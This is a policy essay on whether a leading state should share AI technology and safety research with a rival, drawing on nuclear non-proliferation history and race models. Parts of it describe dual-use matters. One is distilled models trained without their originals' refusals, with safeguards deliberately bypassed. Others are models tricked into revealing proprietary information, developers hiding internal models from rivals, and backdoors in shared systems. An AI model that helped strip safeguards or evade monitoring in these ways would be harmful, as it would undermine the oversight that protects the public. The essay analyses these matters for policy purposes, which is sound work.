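The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became more like the deal in the model about a decade after it was signed. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the countries that supplied nuclear technology, and *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) finds that most of the major suppliers then required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Its case studies show that the offer of nuclear technology persuaded some countries to sign. In 1978, the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on international safeguards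 at all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, did the same in 1992.

The suppliers have not always kept to their own rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, points out that in 2008 they followed the United States in exempting India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. In the model, the leader has to withhold technology from a state that refuses to hold back, but the leading suppliers decided that trade with India was worth more to them than the rule.

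*Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes a long-standing American policy of offering allies something besides technology, the protection of US nuclear forces, in return for their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Both superpowers also pressured their allies. A country such as West Germany had several reasons to stay non-nuclear, and it is hard to say how much the reactors contributed.

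### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Sharing technology may help a rival do what the leader wants to prevent. India is the clearest nuclear example. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year. The reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

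Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. This was true even of help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found little evidence that nuclear power programmes make countries more likely to seek or build a bomb. In a typical year between 1954 and 2000, a country that had a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. But countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised. Once Miller accounts for this, the remaining difference is small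 and could easily be due to chance. Among the countries that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

Miller can't rule out a moderate effect because there are so few weapons programmes to study. Miller counts only power reactors, while Fuhrmann also counts research reactors, training and agreements that never led to a power station. Only Fuhrmann therefore counts the research reactor that Canada supplied to India. Together, the studies suggest that knowledge and research equipment are riskier to share than working power stations.

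Miller's explanation for the weak link matters for AI. A country with nuclear power stations draws scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and international inspectors, and it depends on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country caught building a bomb could therefore lose its fuel supply. Israel and North Korea avoided these problems by building their bombs without a civilian energy programme, and Iraq took the same secret route in the 1980s.

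The nuclear bargain depends on the recipient's continuing need for supplies, whereas Stafford and Trager's deal depends on the laggard's ability to go back to racing. A leader can stop supplying computer chips or online access to AI models, much as a nuclear supplier can stop delivering fuel. It can't take back research findings, which are more like the training that worried Fuhrmann. A leader that shares chips or access therefore keeps more control over its rival, but it also leaves the rival with less power to punish it for breaking its word, and the deal in the model depends on that power.

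### Would a great power give up the decisive technology?

In the model, the laggard agrees to certain defeat because a race would be worse for it. At a lead of 2 in the first example, the deal is worth −2.4 to the laggard and a race −4.7. The deal's value is negative because the technology the laggard receives doesn't quite make up for losing. A government would have to justify accepting such a deal to its own military.

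The Non-Proliferation Treaty never required a great power to trade technology for a rival's restraint. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons by 1968, and the treaty let them keep their weapons with only a vague commitment to disarm eventually. The two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were on the same side of the bargain, and Gavin and colleagues describe them as colluding to keep the bomb from friends and enemies alike. The closest parallel in AI would be for the United States and China to jointly offer technology to other countries that agreed not to build the most powerful systems.

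The 1946 negotiations over the Baruch Plan are a better guide to what a rival great power would accept. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the plan as an early attempt to prevent an arms race while sharing the benefits of a new technology. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, Washington refused, and the talks broke down. In August 1946, Congress passed a law that effectively banned the release of sensitive information even on industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

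The Baruch Plan is an imperfect test of the model because the Americans were offering to eventually give up their own weapons. But the Soviet Union was a capable laggard with a great deal to lose, and the model predicts that such a state will keep racing. Stafford and Trager note that a small country under a great power's protection can take risks that a great power wouldn't. China has no protector, and the state offering it technology would be the one it feared.

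In the model, the harm from losing is also fixed from the start. A promise to treat the loser well would reduce that harm, but the laggard couldn't enforce the promise once the leader had won. Tan's proposal to share the prize has the same problem.

### Can the two kinds of AI be separated?

The model has a single series of discoveries that ends with transformative AI, and the deal separates old discoveries from new ones. The comparison with nuclear power suggests a different deal, in which the leader shares harmless AI and keeps the dangerous kind to itself. Separating old from new spares the negotiators from deciding which technology is dangerous, but it also means that the laggard has to stop all research in the field.

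China would be very unlikely to close its AI laboratories. Stafford and Trager accept that a real agreement might let the laggard do related research, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries do civilian nuclear research. The two sides would then have to agree on which research the laggard may do.

Even nuclear technology can't be cleanly divided into civilian and military uses. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can legally acquire such plants and come close to building a weapon. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, complains that Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and asked the world to believe that it would never build a bomb.

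Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enrichment and on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, because every bomb needs material from one or the other. AI has no equally clear bottleneck between the ordinary and the transformative. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and help design the next model. A cap on the computing power used for training would be easier to define than a ban on dangerous research, but it would hold back the laggard's ordinary AI, which the deal is supposed to improve. There might also be more than one route to transformative AI. Stafford and Trager suggest treating the discoveries they analyze as belonging to one area of AI, so a laggard that kept its promise in that area could still make the breakthrough in another.

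Sharing also keeps the laggard close behind when the leader wins. With a lead of 2, the laggard is three discoveries short when the leader reaches transformative AI, because the leader doesn't share anything after its final discovery. At the rate of discovery in the example, the laggard could catch up in seven or eight periods. This doesn't matter in the model, because the first state to arrive wins for good. But if the leader needed longer than that to turn its breakthrough into a lasting advantage, the laggard could catch up first, and the leader would have given away its technology for a brief head start.

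## Which safety research can a leader share, and when does sharing backfire?

A leader usually gives up less by sharing safety research than by trading technology for restraint, as in the deals Stafford and Trager study. Sharing can be worthwhile even if the leader gets nothing in return. But it can still shrink the leader's lead, and it can backfire because a rival that feels safer may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

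### Weighing the risk against the lead

The leader should share a piece of research if the fall in shared risk, multiplied by what a disaster would cost it, is greater than the cost of the lead it gives away. On the earlier payoff scale, the leader's own safe win is worth 1, a safe win by the rival 1 − η and a disaster 0. Let r be the chance of disaster if the leader shares nothing, and P the leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster. Sharing lowers r by x and P by y. The leader gains if

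x · (1 − η(1 − P)) > (1 − r + x) · η · y.

The left side is the fall in risk times the value of a race that ends safely. The right side is the lost chance of winning times the difference in value between winning and losing. That difference matters only if there is no disaster.

In an invented example, r is 20 percent, P is 80 percent and η is 0.5. A safe race is then worth 0.90 to the leader, so research that cuts the risk to 15 percent is worth 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. If sharing it lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80 percent to 76 percent, the leader loses 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.017 and should share. If its chance falls to 65 percent, it loses 0.064 and should keep the research to itself. The gain and loss are equal when its chance falls by just under 11 percentage points.

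The break-even point depends on how bad the leader considers defeat compared with disaster. Against a mortal enemy (η = 1), the leader breaks even at a loss of less than 5 points. If η is 0.5 and a disaster is worth −4 instead of 0, it breaks even at a loss of 58 points.

The size of the lead affects both sides of the test. Suppose only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the laggard's system has a 40 percent chance of causing one if the laggard wins. The leader knows how to halve that chance. If the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning, sharing the method lowers the risk to both by 8 percentage points. If the leader has a 95 percent chance, sharing lowers the risk by only 1 point, because the laggard is unlikely to win.

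Sharing also reduces a leader's chance of winning by less when its lead is large. By the earlier formula, a small loss of capability lowers a 95 percent chance of winning by about a fifth as many percentage points as it lowers a 60 percent chance. If the laggard can cause a disaster without winning, for example in a failed experiment, it can be dangerous even when it is far behind. The benefit of sharing then stays about the same as the lead grows, while the loss in the leader's chance of winning shrinks. A large lead therefore strengthens the case for sharing if the loser can cause a disaster too, and may weaken it if only the winner can.

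### What each kind of research reveals

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere or help the rival more than the leader. It may also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or let a hostile partner plant a backdoor in a shared system. They consider verification methods and agreed protocols easier subjects for cooperation than evaluations and shared infrastructure. They don't assess alignment techniques as a separate area or try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so their ranking covers only part of the leader's test.

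The table orders five kinds of work roughly by how much they could help a rival build more capable AI.

| Kind of work | Help with capabilities | Main danger to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Very little | Inspectors learn about its hardware, or a hidden flaw lets the rival cheat |
| Incident reports | Little, if they leave out how the system works | A report reveals a weakness before the leader has fixed it |
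| Security practices | Little | The rival learns how the leader protects its own models |
| Evaluations | From very little to a lot | The rival learns how to get more out of its models |
| Alignment techniques | Often a lot | The rival's AI becomes more useful as well as safer |

Verification methods check claims, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. Confirming the figure doesn't teach the inspector how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, limits what inspectors can learn by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Data centre inspections are harder to limit, because a visitor may notice what chips and security systems are there. A state that helps design a verification device could build in a secret way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest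 developing such devices in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

To share incident reports, the two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it has to be to report, and who should be told. In The Straits Times, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that the alert system the United States proposed in September 2026 doesn't require strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. But a channel is useful only if somebody answers, and when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

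Security practices protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to run a copy. The leader benefits if its rival guards its own weights well, since terrorists could misuse a stolen model. Bucknall and colleagues propose common standards, much as countries have agreed on encryption standards while keeping the details of their own systems secret. But helping a rival secure its models also makes them harder for the leader's own spies to reach, which some governments would see as a drawback.

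Evaluations are harder to classify. A test of how often a model makes false or biased statements reveals little, but a test for dangerous skills, such as helping to make a biological weapon, can reveal much more. Testers try to get the model's best possible performance, and a rival can use the same techniques. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" significantly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets a state that wants the skill measure its progress. The leader can avoid much of this problem by sharing the software that runs tests and keeping the sensitive tests to itself.

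Alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, are probably the most valuable research to share and the hardest to share without strengthening a rival. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also better at following instructions, which customers pay for. A leader that had shared the method early would therefore have given its rival a better product.

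Other methods might pass the test more easily. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing them reveals no commercial or military secrets. Some research on monitoring may also pass, since the same researchers see less danger in comparing how well monitoring systems catch misbehaviour than in jointly testing the models themselves.

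Shared infrastructure could range from software to a large computing centre for safety research. Such a centre can also be used to train dangerous systems, but a rival would struggle to make a secret breakthrough on computers that the leader also uses.

Limiting cooperation to incident reporting and procedures for managing risk, as RAND recommends, limits what a leader gives up but excludes the research most likely to prevent a loss of control. Whether a leader should share more depends on what the rival lacks. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times, cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety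 test results with any release in the past year.

These figures suggest that Chinese researchers are learning about safety faster than Chinese companies are putting it into practice, or at least faster than they report doing so. If so, an agreement on testing and reporting could reduce the risk more than another technical paper would, and the leader would give up less. But a company could run good tests and keep the results private, so the figures don't show how careful the other five developers are.

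A government also can't choose whether to share research its scientists have already published. Bucknall and colleagues find that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. The government mainly has to decide whether to share unpublished work inside companies and its own agencies.

### What the United States shared with nuclear rivals

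In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States helped some countries secure their nuclear weapons but withheld similar help from others. Much depends on how hard the technology is to explain. An expert can describe a simple device without revealing much else. If the device is complicated, engineers often have to work together to pass on practical know-how, and they may see some of each other's secrets. This requires trust that can take years to develop.

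The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which were simple devices, essentially combination locks for nuclear weapons. Sharing this information benefited the United States directly, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have started a war that neither government wanted.

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia with the much more complicated job of protecting warheads and nuclear material. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which they measured each other's nuclear tests to work out how to check compliance with limits on testing. Those relationships later made it easier to cooperate on security.

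American and Chinese laboratories exchanged some methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material in the 1990s, but Washington withheld permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. By then, designers were building these locks deep into the warhead, so explaining a modern one could have revealed how the warhead worked. The laboratory exchanges ended after American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

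After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States gave Pakistan fences, detectors and training to protect its nuclear sites, but again withheld the locks. Pakistan also feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable its weapons. A laggard that distrusts the leader can therefore refuse safety technology even when the leader is willing to share it.

Despite its caution, China did cooperate with the United States on some nuclear matters. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries began working together on nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety after relations improved in the early 1970s. Both sides were eager to cooperate. The United States evidently saw a benefit in helping, even though it was far ahead in all of these fields.

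Strategic competition has since derailed official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Experts from the two countries still meet, most recently in July 2026 at a training centre outside Beijing that their governments opened together ten years earlier. RAND concludes from the history of permissive action links that governments may need to start contacts between experts long before they have anything sensitive to share.

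A leader can publish a method for monitoring AI systems, much as American officials could describe a lock for nuclear weapons. But making the method work on a rival's most advanced model might require the leader's engineers to examine the model and its training, which the rival would have good reason to refuse. Sharing AI safety research is also often riskier than sharing a lock, because an alignment technique can make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

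### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Even free and perfectly targeted safety research can increase danger through risk compensation, where people or states take more risks with a technology once it is safer. Risk compensation occurs in the model that Stafford and colleagues use to study laggards that gamble.

In an example from Stafford and colleagues, each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level of knowledge in every period. Deploying the basic version ends the race 50 percent of the time, by victory or disaster, and deploying the advanced version ends it 95 percent of the time. A version that a state understands well has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. They vary the risk of the most powerful version each state can build and look at how the two states respond when one is a level ahead.

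When η is 0.3, there are three patterns of behaviour:

- If the risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses the version it understands better. If the laggard catches up, both switch to the most powerful version.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too. If the laggard catches up, both use the safer version.

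The laggard deploys when the risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. If it waits, its expected loss is about 0.33, mostly because the leader will probably win. Deploying gives it a 50 percent chance of ending the race at once, which reduces that expected loss by half, or about 0.17. A disaster is worth −1, so a risk of about 17 percent cancels out the gain.

With these numbers, the model gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster. The last column repeats the calculation with η at 0.6, the other value that Stafford and colleagues illustrate.

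| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Risk over the whole race, η = 0.3 | Risk over the whole race, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

Suppose safety research cuts the risk of each attempt from 25 percent to 18 percent. When η is 0.3, the overall risk of the race more than doubles, from 4 percent to 9 percent, because the leader no longer waits and both states would use the most powerful version if they drew level. Cutting the risk per attempt further, to 15 percent, raises the overall risk to 16 percent because the laggard starts deploying too. After that, both states are already taking the biggest risk they can, so every further improvement makes the race safer, but even at 6 percent per attempt it is more dangerous than it was at 25 percent.

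With η at 0.6, the same cut from 25 percent to 18 lowers the risk of the race from 27 percent to 19. These states are so hostile that they were already deploying their most powerful versions, so the research makes those versions safer without changing what the states deploy. Risk compensation still occurs between such hostile states, but at a higher level of risk. For example, cutting the risk per attempt from 40 percent to 25 raises the risk of the race from 8 percent to 27.

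So a leader may have more reason to share safety research with a bitter enemy than with a moderate rival. In the example, cutting the risk from 25 to 18 percent raises the leader's expected payoff by 0.07 against the bitter enemy (η = 0.6) and lowers it by 0.01 against the moderate rival (η = 0.3). These figures don't subtract the harm from any lead the leader loses by sharing, which would be greater against the bitter enemy.

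These calculations assume that both states' technology becomes safer at the same time. A leader that shares a method it already uses changes only the laggard's risk, but sharing can still tempt a laggard to stop holding back. Nobody has measured these risks for AI, so the thresholds show how the mechanism works, but a government can't use them to work out where it stands.

When Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022, major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear that unsupervised weapons would kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use, even though they were still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues have a similar worry about automating nuclear command.

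They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk greatly. In the example with η at 0.3, a state starting from an 18 percent risk per attempt would have to get below about 9 percent before the race became safer than it was. Waiting also keeps other scientists from checking the work or building on it, which the example leaves out.

They also suggest improving a less powerful version of the technology so that states choose it over the riskier one. In the model, when η is 0.3 and the most powerful version's risk stays at 18 percent, cutting the risk of the less powerful, better-understood version from 5 percent to 1 lowers the risk of the whole race from 9 percent to less than 2. The drop is this large because both states are now content to use the safer version even if they draw level. A leader could apply the same idea by helping its rival make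 ordinary AI systems reliable before helping it with the most dangerous ones.

### When the rival copies the leader's products

A rival can also learn from the leader's models without permission. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

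*US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that officials named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The officials also said that distillation lowers Chinese research costs and improves military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the practice has gone on since at least late 2024 and developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

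American companies had made similar complaints earlier in the year. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories generated 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said distillation was a normal practice that American firms use too, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the foreign ministry didn't answer the allegations against individual companies or dispute the account of how the companies routed their requests.

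The commerce ministry had made both arguments before, when Washington accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. So the two governments disagree about both what the Chinese companies did and whether distillation is wrong. If distillation is as common as China says, it would be surprising if its companies had never used American models, but that doesn't establish that distillation is the core of their strategy.

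Keeping safety research secret protects less of a leader's advantage when rivals can copy its model by training on the model's answers. If a technique makes the model more helpful, the improvement shows up in those answers, and a rival can train on them without learning the technique. Sharing the technique then gives away less of the lead than it would if the rival had no access to the answers.

A distilled model may inherit the original's skills without its safeguards, because the developer chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. The developer may also deliberately get round the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of tricking American models into revealing proprietary information. If distillation gives the laggard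 powerful systems that it doesn't fully understand, the leader has more to gain from helping the laggard control them.

How much a leader risks by sharing safety methods depends on whether a rival that distils its models can overtake it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that China could "never get ahead" because its companies copy American models. If he is right, the leader risks little by sharing. But a company that saves money by copying can spend it on its own research, so it could still overtake the leader later.

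The dispute also affects how each government interprets an offer to share. American companies are unlikely to volunteer valuable methods to firms they accuse of theft. Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. She recommends keeping the talks separate from bargaining over tariffs and chips, and starting with each side's fears and what it is doing about them. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that the two governments could discuss more sensitive subjects, such as distillation, in later meetings.

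## Is the race safer when each side knows how capable the other is?

Most of the models so far assume that both states know the size of the lead. Real governments rely on intelligence estimates, which can be badly wrong. The leading state could correct its rival's estimate by demonstrating its best systems or admitting inspectors, which would reveal less than sharing the technology itself. But the new information might calm the rival or alarm it.

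Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues, who studied the same cases earlier, thought this resembled AI research in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In the second case, each state knows only its own capability. In the third, each knows both capabilities and therefore the lead, Δ.

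### Good news and bad news

In the model, each state's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, in the same units as safety. We assume for now that the better performer always wins. States that know neither their own capability nor their rival's all choose the same safety level, μ/(2η), up to a maximum of 1. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + η), again up to 1. Strong states choose more safety because they expect to win, and weak ones choose less. If both states know the lead, Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, as before.

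Emery-Xu and colleagues set μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9 in their main example. At these values, states that know nothing run a 20 percent risk of disaster, however capable they are. The formulas give the following risks for three pairs of better-informed states.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 26% | 89% |
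| 1.0 | 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 84% | 89% |

The two strong states in the first row are fairly careful as long as each thinks the other is probably weaker. When they learn that they are almost equally capable, they abandon most of their precautions. In the second row, the leader cuts corners because it fears a close rival. When it learns that it doesn't have one, it can be completely safe. The weak states in the third row are reckless whether or not they know each other's capability.

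In this example, the average risk over all possible pairs is 49 percent whether each state knows only its own capability or also its rival's. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk for some pairs and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel out.

### The curse of too much information

Armstrong and colleagues warn that the danger grows as competitors learn more about capabilities, but their own formulas give more mixed results.

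| Enmity (η) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Neither state knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, because a state that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. But governments can't forget what they know about their own laboratories, so the last two columns matter more in practice.

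When μ is 3, differences in capability usually matter more than what a state could gain by cutting corners. If each state knows only its own capability, the race is dangerous only when both are weak, which is rare. If each also knows the other's, the race is dangerous whenever the two are close, which happens more often. Disclosure therefore roughly doubles the risk. But when μ is 1 and enmity is moderate, disclosure makes the race safer.

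Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They suggest that competitors share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it private otherwise. But they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Why decisive races are more dangerous

Luck also affects who wins, and the race's decisiveness, m, determines how much. A state gains more by cutting safety when the race is more decisive. If two states are equally capable and equally careful and one then cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52.5 percent when m is 1, but to 73 percent when m is 10.

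If η is 0.9 and states know they are equally capable, the risk of disaster is zero when m is 2, 56 percent when m is 5 and 78 percent when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk never falls as decisiveness rises when states know no one's capability or only their own.

There are exceptions when both capabilities are public. A high m also stops a distant laggard from winning by luck, and such a win was the only source of risk in the earlier example with a lead of 0.8.

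Decisiveness (m) also affects whether disclosure is dangerous. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6, the level at which a state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins 77 percent of the time. Below that level, states that discover they are close have less reason to cut safety, because a small cut no longer improves their chance of winning much. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly to a fall in m, because they expect a larger gap between winner and loser.

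The figure of 6 applies only to that example. Even there, the two cases carry almost the same risk when m is infinite, so disclosure does harm when m is high but not extreme. With η at 1 and μ at 3, however, disclosure still adds danger as m approaches infinity.

Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state probably believes m is high if it is confident about how the research will go, as the American government was about the atomic bomb by 1942. They conclude that openness suits the early stages of a technology and secrecy suits the late ones. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because states act on their beliefs about decisiveness.

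### When the loser's carelessness counts too

In these calculations, only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes riskier if the loser can cause one too, because each state then gets less benefit from its own caution. To measure the effect, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's safety the remaining weight. If state i wins, the outcome is safe with probability

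γ·sᵢ + (1 − γ)·sⱼ.

For two level states that know they are level, the payoffs imply a safety level of

2·[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (m·η),

up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9 and m at 5, the risk rises from 56 percent when only the winner's precautions matter to 76 percent when both states' precautions count equally.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a parallel from pollution control. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions, because a country that cuts sulphur keeps more of the benefit.

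The risk rises in all three information cases. When enmity is below its maximum and each state knows only its own capability, weak states become more careful, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. Moderately strong states become the most reckless, and they win more often than weak ones.

### The missile gap and Sputnik

The missile gap of the late 1950s is the main historical example of the harm that secrecy can do. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the Americans, who had 40, learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans rushed to build missiles because they thought they were behind, and that credible information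 might have prevented the build-up.

Later events fit the model less well. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, although it had known since 1961 that it was far ahead. The Manhattan Project also continued after the United States learned that its rival was weak. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war.

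Sputnik better illustrates the opposite danger, that disclosure alarms close rivals, because it hurried the Americans into launching their own satellite. But the Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching first, so it is hard to tell whether the Americans were reacting to how close the race was or to the humiliation of being beaten.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss South Africa, which worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990. Its rivals didn't start a race, which is consistent with the idea that secrecy can keep close competitors from racing. But the case doesn't show that they would have raced if they had known about the program.

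These few cases give more support to the claim that bad news speeds up a race than to the claim that good news slows one down. The missile race is also an awkward test of the model, which is about accidents with a new technology, because that race was mostly about the number of missiles and the main danger was war.

### Hidden models and the time to detection

A state that has agreed to hold back needs to know whether its rival has sped up, and an AI developer can hide that by keeping its newest models inside the laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh add this kind of concealment to their pacing model, in which evenly matched players advance only as fast as safety research allows. A new internal AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, during which it earns no profit and adds no danger.

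A player that cheats can race at the top speed of 1 for that whole lag, L, before its rival notices. Meanwhile the rival moves only at the speed of safety research, g, so the cheat gains a lead of (1 − g)·L. The rival then starts racing too, but it has the same top speed and never catches up. A player therefore gains more from cheating when the lag is longer.

Whether the detection lag matters depends on how dangerous a race would be. If the hazard is below the model's lower cutoff, players race even when they can see everything, so restraint fails at any lag. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the extra profit from racing isn't worth the danger even for a player that could never be caught, so restraint can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, restraint can survive only if the lag is below a critical length.

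The earlier example gives a sense of scale. One unit of time is again 30 years, and the hazard here is constant above the safety threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | None |
| 2.0% | 2.6 years |
| 2.3% | 5.9 years |
| 3.0% | 18 years |
| 3.3% or more | Any |

These lags are long because the race in the example is slow. If everything happened ten times as fast, with a hazard of 20 percent a year, the longest tolerable lag would be about three months. A short enough lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

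Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the organisation METR, inside companies to report on internal models. A government would concede much more by letting a rival's inspectors do the same.

In the *Racing to Ruin* model, where nobody can restart after stopping, Fudenberg and Koh find that getting news of a rival's stop sooner can destroy cooperation between players who have little trust in each other. Suppose each player thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, rather than a type that never stops. If news of a stop takes 2.5 units of time on average, two rational players can agree to stop together. If it takes 1 unit, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, a player can risk stopping first and waiting for the other to follow. So a modest improvement in monitoring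 could be worse than no improvement.

### Should a leader reveal its position?

The formulas reduce to a simple rule when there is no agreement and the better performer always wins. Unless the leader is already completely safe, mutual disclosure benefits both states when the laggard's capability is below 1/(1 + η) of the leader's and harms both when it is above. With η at 0.9, the dividing line is 53 percent. Disclosure raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.53 to 1 in the second row of the first table, but lowers it from 0.74 to 0.11 in the first row.

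A state has good reason to prove a large lead but keep quiet about a small one. If China is only slightly behind the United States, precise public measurements of the gap could make both countries less careful, at least if winning the race would be decisive. This argument for secrecy is weaker when luck helps determine who wins.

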